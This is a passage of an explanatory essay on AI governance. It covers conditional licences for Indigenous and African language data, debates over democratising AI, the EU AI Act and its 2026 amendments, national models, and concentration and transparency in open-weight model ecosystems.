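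The way each licence divides its users has odd effects. Nwulite Obodo requires a benefit from users in countries on the World Bank's high-income list. China is not on that list, so a small American university must provide a benefit while a Chinese AI company need not. An American company might avoid the duty by downloading the data through an office in Nairobi. Esethu makes that harder, because a business counts as African only if it is registered and headquartered in Africa, or if its largest shareholding is African.

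None of these licences is open source, because an open-source licence must allow free use for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's rules for software forbid discrimination against groups of people or fields of work. Nwulite Obodo discriminates by country, Esethu by purpose and nationality, and the Kaitiakitanga licence by purpose. When Okorie, Omino and their colleagues proposed their licence, some advocates of openness resisted it because they feared it would restrict access to shared resources.

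A developer could still use such data in an open-source AI system in some cases, since the Initiative asks only for a detailed description of training data that nobody may legally share. Sometimes the alternative to a conditional licence is no release at all, rather than an open licence. Rajab and colleagues mention a collection of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations, which its makers never released because they could find no licence that would benefit the people who created it. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk with Stefan Baack that the Initiative published, Kasia Odrozek proposed widening openness to include clear public rules that a community sets for its own data. These licences would then count as open, but openness would no longer promise that anyone can build on the work without asking permission.

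Enforcement is the weak point of all three. A community would have to find out that a company had used its data, which is difficult when developers do not list their sources, and then pay lawyers in the company's country. Kukutai (2024) notes that the Māori language is legally recognised as a *taonga*, or treasure, that belongs to the Māori people, but OpenAI still trained Whisper on it. A licence also does not bind someone who gets similar recordings elsewhere. Te Hiku's terms covered the voices it had collected, so OpenAI could train on Māori speech from the rest of the web. In practice, Te Hiku's strongest protection is keeping its recordings on its own platform and letting others use its speech recognition through an online service.

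There is little evidence yet on whether conditional licences earn anything. As of April 2026, Nwulite Obodo covered one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. Esethu's first dataset has ten hours of isiXhosa from eight speakers. The dataset is technically useful. Fine-tuning an open model on it cut the share of words the model got wrong from 35.6% to 31%, though the test used only two speakers and 40 minutes of audio.

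The forecast of its income is much less convincing. Rajab and colleagues project that spending licence fees on new recordings could expand the dataset from ten hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to create and grows by 20% each quarter. Over a year, that comes to about 16% of the original cost (3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728)%), enough for less than two more hours at the same price.

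### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Open access can also harm a language when outsiders add to its public record. In 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, which anyone could edit. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over managing the edition and found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of its content, many of them by pasting in machine translations. He deleted most of the articles and eventually asked Wikipedia's language committee to close the edition. The committee agreed.

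Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and for a small language it may be one of the largest. Models that learn from bad Greenlandic will produce more of it, which someone may then post online. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) describes a similar loop for Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan whose speakers may also switch to a bigger language because AI serves it better. Experiments have shown that models produce less varied text when developers repeatedly train them on machine-written text, but Chang treats the effect on what people speak and write as a hypothesis.

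A Greenlandic institution with authority over the site could have kept the worst text out, but it could not have made more people write for the site, and few Greenlandic speakers were contributing. Protecting text from outsiders helps most when speakers of the language are already writing it.

### Data commons proposals in 2026

Several organisations are looking for an arrangement between releasing data freely and refusing to share it, usually called a data commons. The term can mislead, because a commons in this sense is not open to everybody. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes a commons from open access by its defined membership.

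On September 22, 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, brought Indigenous leaders, companies and foundations together in New York to discuss such arrangements for languages and cultural knowledge. The conclusions, summarised in AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), are that communities should set the conditions of access and take part in decisions from the earliest stages of design. The GovLab is also running a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects. None of this is binding, and AIthropology Lab points out that a company that builds AI helped to convene the meeting, while communities still have less money and technical skill to negotiate with.

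Other proposals come from people who used to favour full openness. Ushahidi, a non-profit founded in Kenya, has collected reports from the public about violence, elections and disasters since 2008. In *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*, Ushahidi's head says her instinct is still to publish these reports, because AI systems know too little about African life, but she fears exposing the people who sent them. She is studying what rules a community should agree on before Ushahidi shares anything. The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, already lets providers choose who may use their data and for what purpose.

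A company can also give up ownership from the start. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which Google does not own the speech it collects, Indigenous staff lead the recording, and an Indigenous committee advises on governance. The team is still looking for a framework that would let Indigenous people decide how the speech is used in the future. Until it finds one, the committee's role is closer to consulting than governing.

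### The costs of restriction, and who holds the key

Critics worry that these arrangements will leave some languages out of the systems most people use. Ole-Henrik Bjørkmo Lifjell of the Sámi Parliament's governing council warned in the Internet Governance Forum's *Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025) that big companies may see no profit in Indigenous languages. A company that expects to earn little from a language may drop it rather than negotiate. The United Nations (2026) adds that poor representation in training data could lead AI to reduce thousands of communities to a few stereotypes. At the clinic, the harm would fall on families who speak only the minority language. If the elders' recordings remained unavailable for training, the next foreign model might work no better for those families than the last.

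Refusing to share language data achieves less when much of the language is already online. Te Hiku's refusal did not keep Māori out of Whisper or ChatGPT, because companies and the public had already put plenty of Māori on the web. A people with almost nothing online could keep its language out of commercial models, which gives it more bargaining power, but its speakers also lose more if the talks fail.

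Open collection has also had successes. Volunteers read sentences aloud for Mozilla's Common Voice, which anyone can use. It holds more than 30,000 hours of recordings in over 180 languages, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025). Restricting access can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Te Hiku's history acknowledges that communities that withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation may also keep it from their own members, so that nobody passes it on.

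Someone also has to control access to the data, and that person or body may not speak for everyone. Te Hiku, for example, answers to five tribes in the far north, but most Māori belong to other tribes. Taiuru, who warned of a new colonisation through data, has written that Māori are "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising the language. He points to an online dictionary that charges its users, and to translators who never shared the terms they coined for Android phones. He has also proposed five licences based on Te Hiku's, because he thinks existing ones rely too much on European ideas of property.

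Esethu has a similar gap between its aims and its legal terms. Rajab and colleagues want native speakers to keep ownership, but they also say the data's curators remain its stewards, and the fees go to one of the two parties to the commercial agreement. The Dholuo project did better because the people who helped create the dataset discussed in workshops how to share it and chose the Nwulite Obodo licence themselves, although they were a small group among about five million speakers.

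## The case for leaving values to governments and law

Anyone who sits on a community's council or controls its data has to explain what gives them the right to speak for everyone else. Members of a parliament can answer that voters chose them and can replace them. People who hold the last of the five positions therefore conclude that legislatures, and the courts and regulators that apply their laws, should decide which values an AI system serves.

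The law may already settle some of the questions that divide the clinic's families. Many countries give competent adults the right to hear their own diagnoses, and forbid a clinic to tell a mother that her grown daughter asked about contraception. If the region has such laws, the contractor cannot legally retrain the chatbot to break them, and the patients' council cannot legally vote to do so. The daughter would then be protected regardless of who downloaded the model or who came to a council meeting.

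Open release gives the public access to a model, but *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* argues that democratic control also takes "institutionally organised responsibility", for example regulators with a right to inspect the model. Only a public authority can order a clinic to stop using an openly released model such as Apertus.

### Himmelreich's argument

The best-known philosophical defence of this position is Johannes Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022). Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its development to its deployment. He does not object to democracy, and thinks its existing forms can do most of what is needed.

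Himmelreich argues that power needs public authorisation when it coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives, or organises cooperation among them. A state that taxes its citizens meets all three conditions. He argues that an AI system by itself meets none. When a welfare office uses a model to choose whom to investigate, the coercion comes from the office, which could investigate people without the model and already answers to elected politicians. Legitimacy therefore does not require a separate vote on the model.

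It would also be redundant, because legislatures and regulators already decide broad questions, such as what counts as unlawful discrimination or how safe a medical product has to be. Himmelreich would leave narrower decisions, such as which data to train a model on, to developers and other experts.

His third objection is that participation takes so many resources that it creates new injustices. If ten public systems affected a woman's life and she gave two hours a month to the council for each, she would spend 240 hours a year in meetings, or six working weeks. A retired lawyer might manage that, but a mother with two jobs could not, so councils meant to help people like her could end up giving the lawyer more influence.

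Himmelreich also calls broad participation morally myopic and the wrong response to injustice. The clinic's families might vote on how the chatbot should break bad news without considering patients of another faith who will arrive next year. And if most of the families look down on unmarried mothers, a vote will not make the chatbot treat those mothers more kindly.

He proposes instead to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For example, a health ministry might have to publish its reasons for approving a chatbot and defend them before a parliamentary committee.

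Some people who favour participation accept part of this argument. Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), concede that democratic institutions and laws are better placed to settle some norms. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* prefers indirect democratic oversight because direct participation could be costly and burden citizens heavily. But it expects more of AI systems than of ordinary bureaucracies, since people could contest a decision directly with the system.

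### Replies to Himmelreich

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) accept that participation is expensive but reject the claim that AI doesn't coerce. They argue that medicine, finance and the courts now depend on AI so heavily that people in modern societies cannot opt out. They also think that a system's effects don't all come from the society around it, because its designers build values into it, such as a particular definition of fairness. They propose that representative groups take part, rather than everybody, and that these groups be able to refuse a system altogether.

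The first of these replies shows only that AI needs public control of some kind, which Himmelreich could accept. Nobody can opt out of the electricity grid either, and most people are content for a regulator to supervise it.

The second reply is stronger, because it casts doubt on his division between broad decisions for legislatures and narrow ones for experts. Whether Amsterdam's Smart Check should consider an applicant's age is a narrow question about data, but also a question about whether the city may treat young and old applicants differently. The Participation Council got age removed. Legislators can forbid discrimination in general terms, but someone still has to choose the 15 characteristics Smart Check uses.

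Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, doubts that existing institutions are as capable as the argument requires. Lawmakers often lack the expertise to keep up with AI, and research on American politics has found that policy responds more to industry and the richest citizens than to the working and middle classes. Lin also points out that Himmelreich mostly considers forms of democracy that count votes. Citizens' panels, whose members deliberate before reaching a view, might avoid some of the problems he describes.

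Legislatures also delegate some of these decisions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) observes in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that experts and interest groups usually develop technical standards and accountability procedures outside ordinary politics. The EU's AI Act, for example, relies on standards bodies to work out what many of its requirements mean in practice. Company engineers do much of the drafting, and the public does not vote on what the Act means by "accuracy".

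In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, agree with Himmelreich that authority needs the right source. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they distinguish "democratic agents" from "agents of democracy". People authorise a democratic agent to make decisions on their behalf, either directly, as when Europeans elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when their governments appoint the European Commission. An agent of democracy merely strengthens values such as transparency and inclusion in how it makes decisions.

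On this account, OpenAI's survey could make the company an agent of democracy if the effort was sincere, but no survey could make it a democratic agent, because nobody authorised it to decide for them. That favours governments over developers, but not everywhere, because no institution has this kind of authority over the whole world, and Himmelreich recognises that the society living under AI is global. Erman and Furendal also object to judging AI governance only by its results, since that ignores who set the goals. By their standard, even an efficient regulator would be inadequate if it carried out an agenda written by the companies it supervises.

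### What the EU's AI Act gives affected people

The AI Act shows what a community gets when legislators do take up the subject. It puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, including deciding who receives public benefits, which would probably cover a system like Smart Check. Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess a listed system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. So must banks and insurers that use certain scoring tools. The assessment must name the "groups likely to be affected", the harms they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The organisation then sends the results to a regulator.

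Article 27 does not require anyone to ask those groups what they think. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, says only that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected people. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most organisations to involve such representatives as far as possible and allow six weeks for responses, but the final law left this out. Under the Act, Amsterdam would have had to write down how Smart Check might harm welfare applicants, but it could still have gone ahead after the Participation Council asked it to stop.

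Individuals get firmer rights. Organisations that use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them so. People seriously harmed by such a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a regulator. These rights help one person after one decision, so they would not have revealed Smart Check's bias against women. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), may help with such biases because it lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

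The same amendment delays most of these protections. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new deadlines, which fall in 2027 and 2028:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as benefits, including the rights impact assessment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
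| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council explain that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. That may justify giving companies more time, but welfare applicants have to wait another 16 months for an assessment of their rights, and very little in that assessment depends on an engineering standard.

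Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, shows that the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone markets or uses them for a high-risk purpose, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. A volunteer who publishes a dialect chatbot therefore has few duties, while a welfare office that uses the same model to judge claims has the full set. This puts the responsibility on the organisation that affected people deal with.

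A separate exemption covers general-purpose models. Developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on a model if they release it under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. This standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the data. A developer could therefore qualify for the exemption without publishing enough for anyone to check what the model learned about a particular community.

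The largest models lose the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. This estimate uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens).

### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

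In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature. Countries from outside Europe may also join. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes the convention as binding, although it binds only the countries that ratify it. Under Article 19, each of them "shall seek to ensure" that important questions about AI are "duly considered through public discussion and multistakeholder consultation", but only "as appropriate", which is for governments to decide.

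Another article, on managing risk, requires governments to make sure that risk assessments consider the views of people whose rights a system may affect, again "where appropriate". Article 27 of the AI Act lacks this provision, but it still provides only for consultation. A government could satisfy the convention by holding hearings on AI in hospitals and then approving a chatbot that most of the speakers opposed. The convention also applies more firmly to public authorities, and to companies acting for them, than to other companies, for which each country may choose its own measures.

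The United Nations has created a forum with a much wider membership and even less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to involve "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", and scheduled the first meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly also created a panel of 40 scientists to write an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue covers only non-military AI, and its chairs will produce a summary rather than rules. Small countries and civil society groups can tell powerful governments and companies what they want, but those governments and companies do not have to act on it. On Arnstein's ladder this would be consultation, even for some of the governments taking part.

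### Governments that build models

Governments can use regulation to prohibit a foreign company's model from doing certain things, but regulation is a poor way to make the model understand a country's jokes, history or manners. Some governments have therefore paid for their own models. The political case for these models rests on culture and independence, and is separate from how well they perform.

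Taiwan has an especially clear reason to give its government a role in shaping AI's values. In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, its national academy, released a language model that gave October 1, China's National Day, as the national holiday. The researcher had adapted an American model using data that came partly from mainland China. The academy withdrew the adapted model within days. Taiwan's government was already funding a model called TAIDE, partly so that residents would not have to rely on systems that reflected Beijing's view of them. A Taiwanese user might reasonably want the government to prevent such answers, since no foreign developer has a strong reason to do so.

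Other governments cite both culture and dependence on foreign suppliers as reasons to support national models. The Dutch government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a model meant to respect Dutch and European values and reduce reliance on big foreign companies. Singapore committed S$70 million in 2023 to the programme behind SEA-LION, arguing that Western models did not reflect Southeast Asia's languages and cultures. India chose the company Sarvam in 2025 to build a national model on subsidised processors. Domestic courts also have jurisdiction over a domestic model, and a foreign government cannot switch it off.

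A government that builds a national model has to decide whose languages and customs it should reflect. India's constitution lists 22 languages for official recognition, but the 2011 census counted 121 with at least 10,000 speakers. A programme that covers the 22 would serve most Indians in a language they know, but would give speakers of the other 99 another reason to abandon their own. The clinic's region could have the same problem if its customs differ from the capital's. A model built in the capital might misjudge the region's families as badly as one built in California, and would do so with the government's authority.

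Andy Masley worries in the blog post *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that people can use democracy as a reason to find out what the majority values and impose it on everyone else. He notes that governing norms stop Christians from forcing non-Christians to go to church. Constitutional rights would similarly stop a government from making the clinic's families use a chatbot that preached to them. But those rights would not require a national model to speak a minority's language or describe its customs fairly, and this kind of neglect is often lawful.

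Under Article 19 of the UN's declaration on Indigenous rights, governments should consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. A legislature could also give a community authority of its own, as Norway's did on some matters when it created the Sámi Parliament. Someone who trusts legislatures can therefore accept community councils, provided a law creates them and courts can overrule them.

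### China's core socialist values

China's government has gone furthest in writing values into law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to "uphold the core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics.

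The 12 core values that China's Communist Party published in 2012 include prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, equality, patriotism and friendship. Few people anywhere would object to the list, so what matters is who decides what the words mean. Officials made the values testable in a technical standard from February 2024. A company has to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and when testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. To limit evasion, the standard also lets a model refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of permissible questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and customs.

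The Chinese government says in the Measures that it aims to promote the healthy development of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Abroad, it appeals to sovereignty in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that countries providing AI to others should respect their sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. This might persuade a government in Africa or Latin America that dislikes American chatbots. The Taiwanese case for TAIDE uses much the same principle against China.

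Himmelreich's argument depends on institutions that people can vote out, so it does not support China's rule. Chinese voters cannot remove the party that defines the values, although the regulator did invite comments on a draft and softened some of it, including a demand that generated content be true and accurate. A Tibetan who asks a chatbot about the Dalai Lama, or a Uyghur who asks about fasting, will get an answer that fits the party's view of Tibetan or Uyghur culture, and campaigning for a different answer would be risky. By the definition of cultural alignment used here, such a model may fit these communities badly even if it fits the state's norms closely.

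The rule also affects people it does not formally cover. DeepSeek's R1 still evaded questions about Taiwan when people abroad downloaded and ran it, so a student in Chile could get the Chinese Communist Party's position in a homework answer.

### People outside the deciding country

Laws made in one country regularly affect people who had no vote on them. The AI Act's scope explicitly includes "affected persons that are located in the Union", as quoted by Osborne Clarke. The Act covers foreign developers who sell in the EU and foreign systems whose output people use there, but generally not a European company that sells a chatbot only in Malawi.

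A European consulate might use AI to assess a visa application from a woman in Lagos. The Act lists visa decisions among its high-risk uses, so from December 2027 the responsible authority will have to assess the system's effect on applicants' rights. But she is outside the Union, so it is doubtful whether she can claim the Act's right to an explanation. She also cannot vote for the government that will decide her application. The migrants in Ticino whose papers Apertus translates at least live in the canton, where they can find a lawyer or a journalist.

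One answer is that Nigeria can regulate chatbots sold there, and its voters can judge the results. This works better for a large market than for a small one, because a company loses little by leaving a small market. GIGA, a German research institute, describes the United States and China as dominating AI development, while the United States and the EU seek to dominate its governance and a large group of countries struggles to stay relevant. A company may also apply European rules to its product everywhere because one version is cheaper to maintain. Nigerians might then get safer products, but they would also get Europe's judgment about what a chatbot should say. The British policy institute Chatham House warns that governance of "global" technology may fit poorly in places its makers do not know, and that a risk assessment written for Britain or the United States should not simply be reused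 for Bangladesh or Kenya.

In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Erman and Furendal start from the idea that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. But who should have a say, they add, depends on why one values democracy. If democracy matters because it protects people from power they cannot escape, a visa applicant has a much stronger claim to a say than a Nigerian who occasionally asks a European chatbot for recipes.

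Their work also suggests a way to represent such people without a world parliament. States have sometimes delegated authority to independent organisations, as they did in the Geneva Conventions, which gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Governments could give a similar body the right to inspect AI systems on behalf of people abroad and hear their complaints. The Red Cross has access to prisoners of war because nearly every state signed the Conventions. An AI inspector would likewise need the consent of the countries where the systems are built, chiefly the United States and China.

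## Does access to a model give a community power over it?

Supporters of open models say the models let communities act without waiting for a developer, a council or a parliament to agree. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the organisation's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, writes of the people behind three examples that "none of them asked permission": Te Hiku Media's Māori speech models, the Swiss model Apertus, and a model that farmers in East Africa run on phones without a signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

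But the three groups have different kinds of power. Te Hiku and the developers of Apertus built their models and can change them. The farmers can keep using their model if its developer disappears, but few of them could retrain it to recognise a new disease. Access means being able to obtain, run and study a model. Power over a model also requires being able to change how it behaves where it affects the community, or to stop others from changing it.

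### How much open-weight developers disclose

A community that wants to change a model first needs to know what went into it. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities run a regular index of what AI companies disclose. The third and most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four concern how the company made its main model, including the data, labour and computing. Thirty concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

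The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to report on themselves. The team compiled reports on six more from public documents, which they searched for alongside an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company then saw its scores and could contest them, which raised the average by almost ten points. Overlooked documents are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores.

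The final average was 40.69 out of 100. Five of the companies had released the weights of their main model, and their scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs scored 66. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. Writer, an American company that kept its main model's weights private, scored 72.

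The answers about training data matter most to a small community. Five questions cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it. IBM satisfied all five. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed only the size, and AI21 Labs satisfied none. If the clinic's contractor had downloaded the main model from any of these companies except IBM, the company's disclosures would not have shown how much of the training text was in the region's language.

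DeepSeek and Alibaba also earned nothing for monitoring their models after release. One of the questions there asks whether the company tells people how to send feedback and summarises what it receives. (The researchers, who all work in the United States, concede that they may have missed some Chinese disclosures, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search.)

Publishing the weights earns a company only one of the 100 points, and a company's reasons for publishing weights differ from its reasons for explaining how it made them. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits make it risky for companies to discuss training data, and that companies may see their computing as a competitive advantage. Business customers press them to disclose more, because these customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.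 A clinic that downloads a free model has no contract to negotiate, so it has much less influence over what the developer tells it.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall partly reflects a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine stayed the same. Downloads from Hugging Face are better evidence of a decline. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads from the site between June 2020 and August 2025. The share that went to models whose training data was both named and public fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

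A company could disclose everything the index covers, score 100, and still make every decision itself, because the index does not measure whether the people a model affects had a say in it. Its closest questions concern feedback and whether some body, inside or outside the company, reviews the model before release.

### Who releases and adapts open models

Some of the download data should encourage people who favour openness. Before 2023, companies accounted for 69% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail, but by 2025 their share had fallen to 37%. The share for individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%. The change began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Thousands of hobbyists cheaply adapted it to draw in particular styles, without needing anyone to approve the results.

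But this freedom has not spread evenly. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, those from Chinese organisations made up 17.1% of downloads and those from American ones 15.8%. No African or Latin American country was in the top ten. Singapore, home of SEA-LION, and Switzerland each had 0.2%, though Switzerland's Apertus came out just after the records end. The researchers did not record where individuals live, so some of the hobbyists may well live in Africa or Latin America.

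People who adapt models also work within limits that others set. The mean size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users can run the largest models, while most use models that fit on an ordinary computer. Groups of volunteers and small companies compress large models and repackage them for home use, and three of these groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. They help people who could not otherwise run the models, but they also influence which models those people can use.

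Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is partly the work of the same Albert Hirschman who wrote about exit and voice. It adds up the squares of the competitors' market shares:

*H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Longpre and colleagues measured concentration on a scale where a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal competitors score 0.1. They found that concentration among models, developers and countries fell steeply after 2022, then started to rise again in 2025.

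Later figures suggest that the rise continued. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models until March 2026. The table applies the index to the report's running totals for three regions.

| | Downloads by March 2025 | Share | Downloads by March 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 29% | 1,150 million | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 52% | 723 million | 36% |
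| Europe | 65 million | 19% | 163 million | 8% |
| Concentration (*H*) | | 0.39 | | 0.45 |

Three equal regions would score 0.33. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads by March 2026, or 46% of the total. Longpre and colleagues had found that Qwen and DeepSeek together made up only 14% of recent downloads, but they also counted image and speech models, and credited repackaged copies to the groups that repackaged them.

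Qwen's lead is even larger among people who modify models. In February 2026, 69% of the new adaptations that Lambert and Brand counted were based on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. Developers in dozens of countries may therefore be building on the same company's choices about training text. They can keep the Qwen models they already have, but they depend on Alibaba for new ones.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated software downloads small models repeatedly, while a hospital network might download a model once and use it for thousands of patients. Download counts also miss adaptations that organisations keep to themselves, which would include Ticino's translation model if the canton never uploaded it.

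### Exit and a model's values

Developers switch models when a better one becomes available. Meta's Llama was the basis of 44% of new adaptations in August 2024 but only 11% by February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models, Meta's share of the text processed by leading open models fell from 37.4% to zero over seven months in 2025. The risk of losing users this quickly gives a company a strong reason to listen to them.

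A developer mostly has reason to listen to its users about performance. Lambert and Brand observe that people tend to pick the best open model available, so a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use. DeepSeek's R1 was the most downloaded model less than a year old in August 2025, even though it evaded questions about Taiwan. Many of its users probably wanted help with mathematics or programming and never noticed. The evasion matters a great deal to someone in Taipei, but DeepSeek loses little if one user among millions leaves.

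If the clinic stops using a foreign developer's model because the chatbot ignores elders, the developer will not notice the change in its download figures. Threatening to leave works when many users share a complaint, but cultural complaints usually come from a few. A small community gains more from being able to alter its own copy of the model than from pressuring the developer by leaving.

### The drift towards English

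If open weights lead people to adapt models to their own cultures, the adapted versions should cover more languages than the originals, or at least different ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) checked the labels on 1.86 million Hugging Face models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Of the models that listed any language, more than 75% listed English and 4.4% listed Chinese, the second most common.

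They then compared models with the versions that other people had made from them. The adapted versions listed fewer languages than the originals, and the shift was overwhelmingly towards English. A multilingual model often becomes an English one when somebody fine-tunes it. They found no similar shift towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese models.

Some of the drift may be only in the labels. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, note that people who upload datasets to the same site mostly enter details such as language themselves, and many leave them out. A model fine-tuned on English examples may also keep much of its Portuguese, and the clinic itself would want to specialise in one language. Still, if local adaptation were the main use of open weights, a large share of the specialised versions should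 be in languages other than English.

In a model family like IBM's Granite 3.1, most people who take part build on what a few others have done. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, people had made 146 versions of Granite 3.1. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original, and 13 of these only compressed it to run on smaller machines. The other five were fine-tuned, and two of them were the ancestors of all the remaining 128 versions.

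Adapted versions also come with shorter descriptions, about half as long as those of their parent models, and about 30% of adapted versions have descriptions that mention automatic generation. Families at the clinic who wanted to know what the contractor had changed might find only a few lines of standard text, even if the original developer had been unusually open about its model.

Licences change too. In 15% of about 320,000 pairs, the adapted version had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires people to pass on its terms, including restrictions on use. When people who adapted the models changed the licence, they most often chose Apache or MIT, neither of which has such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be open is stronger than the fear of being sued. A patients' council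 that released a chatbot on condition that nobody remove its protections for young women would probably do no better than Google at getting its terms passed on.

### Who makes the decisions in open projects

Traditional open-source software projects often let outsiders propose changes and, over time, earn a role in running the project. Open models usually work differently. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The organizations behind the projects ranged from large companies to volunteer groups, and their governance ranged from central control by a company to loose networks of contributors. Only a select group tended to take part in a project's early stages, and wider participation came after release.

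By the time outsiders get access to a model, its developer has usually chosen the training text and decided what the model should prefer, which are the hardest decisions to reverse. Outsiders can report a fault, suggest an improvement or make their own version, but the original developer can ignore them.

Outsiders often do not stay long either. Linåker and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face which found that people gather around a new model when it comes out and soon move on to the next one. Those who contact a model's developers mostly ask for documentation, help or wider access. Also, 1% of the models receive 99% of the downloads. If the clinic's contractor published a good local model, there might be no lasting group to look after it.

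Giving people access to a model without control over it suits companies well. Mark Zuckerberg has explained that Meta released Llama to build an ecosystem, because the more people use it, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better". People who fix problems or write tools for Llama can make it more valuable to Meta. They get a free model in return, which many of them would consider fair, but they gain no control over the next version.

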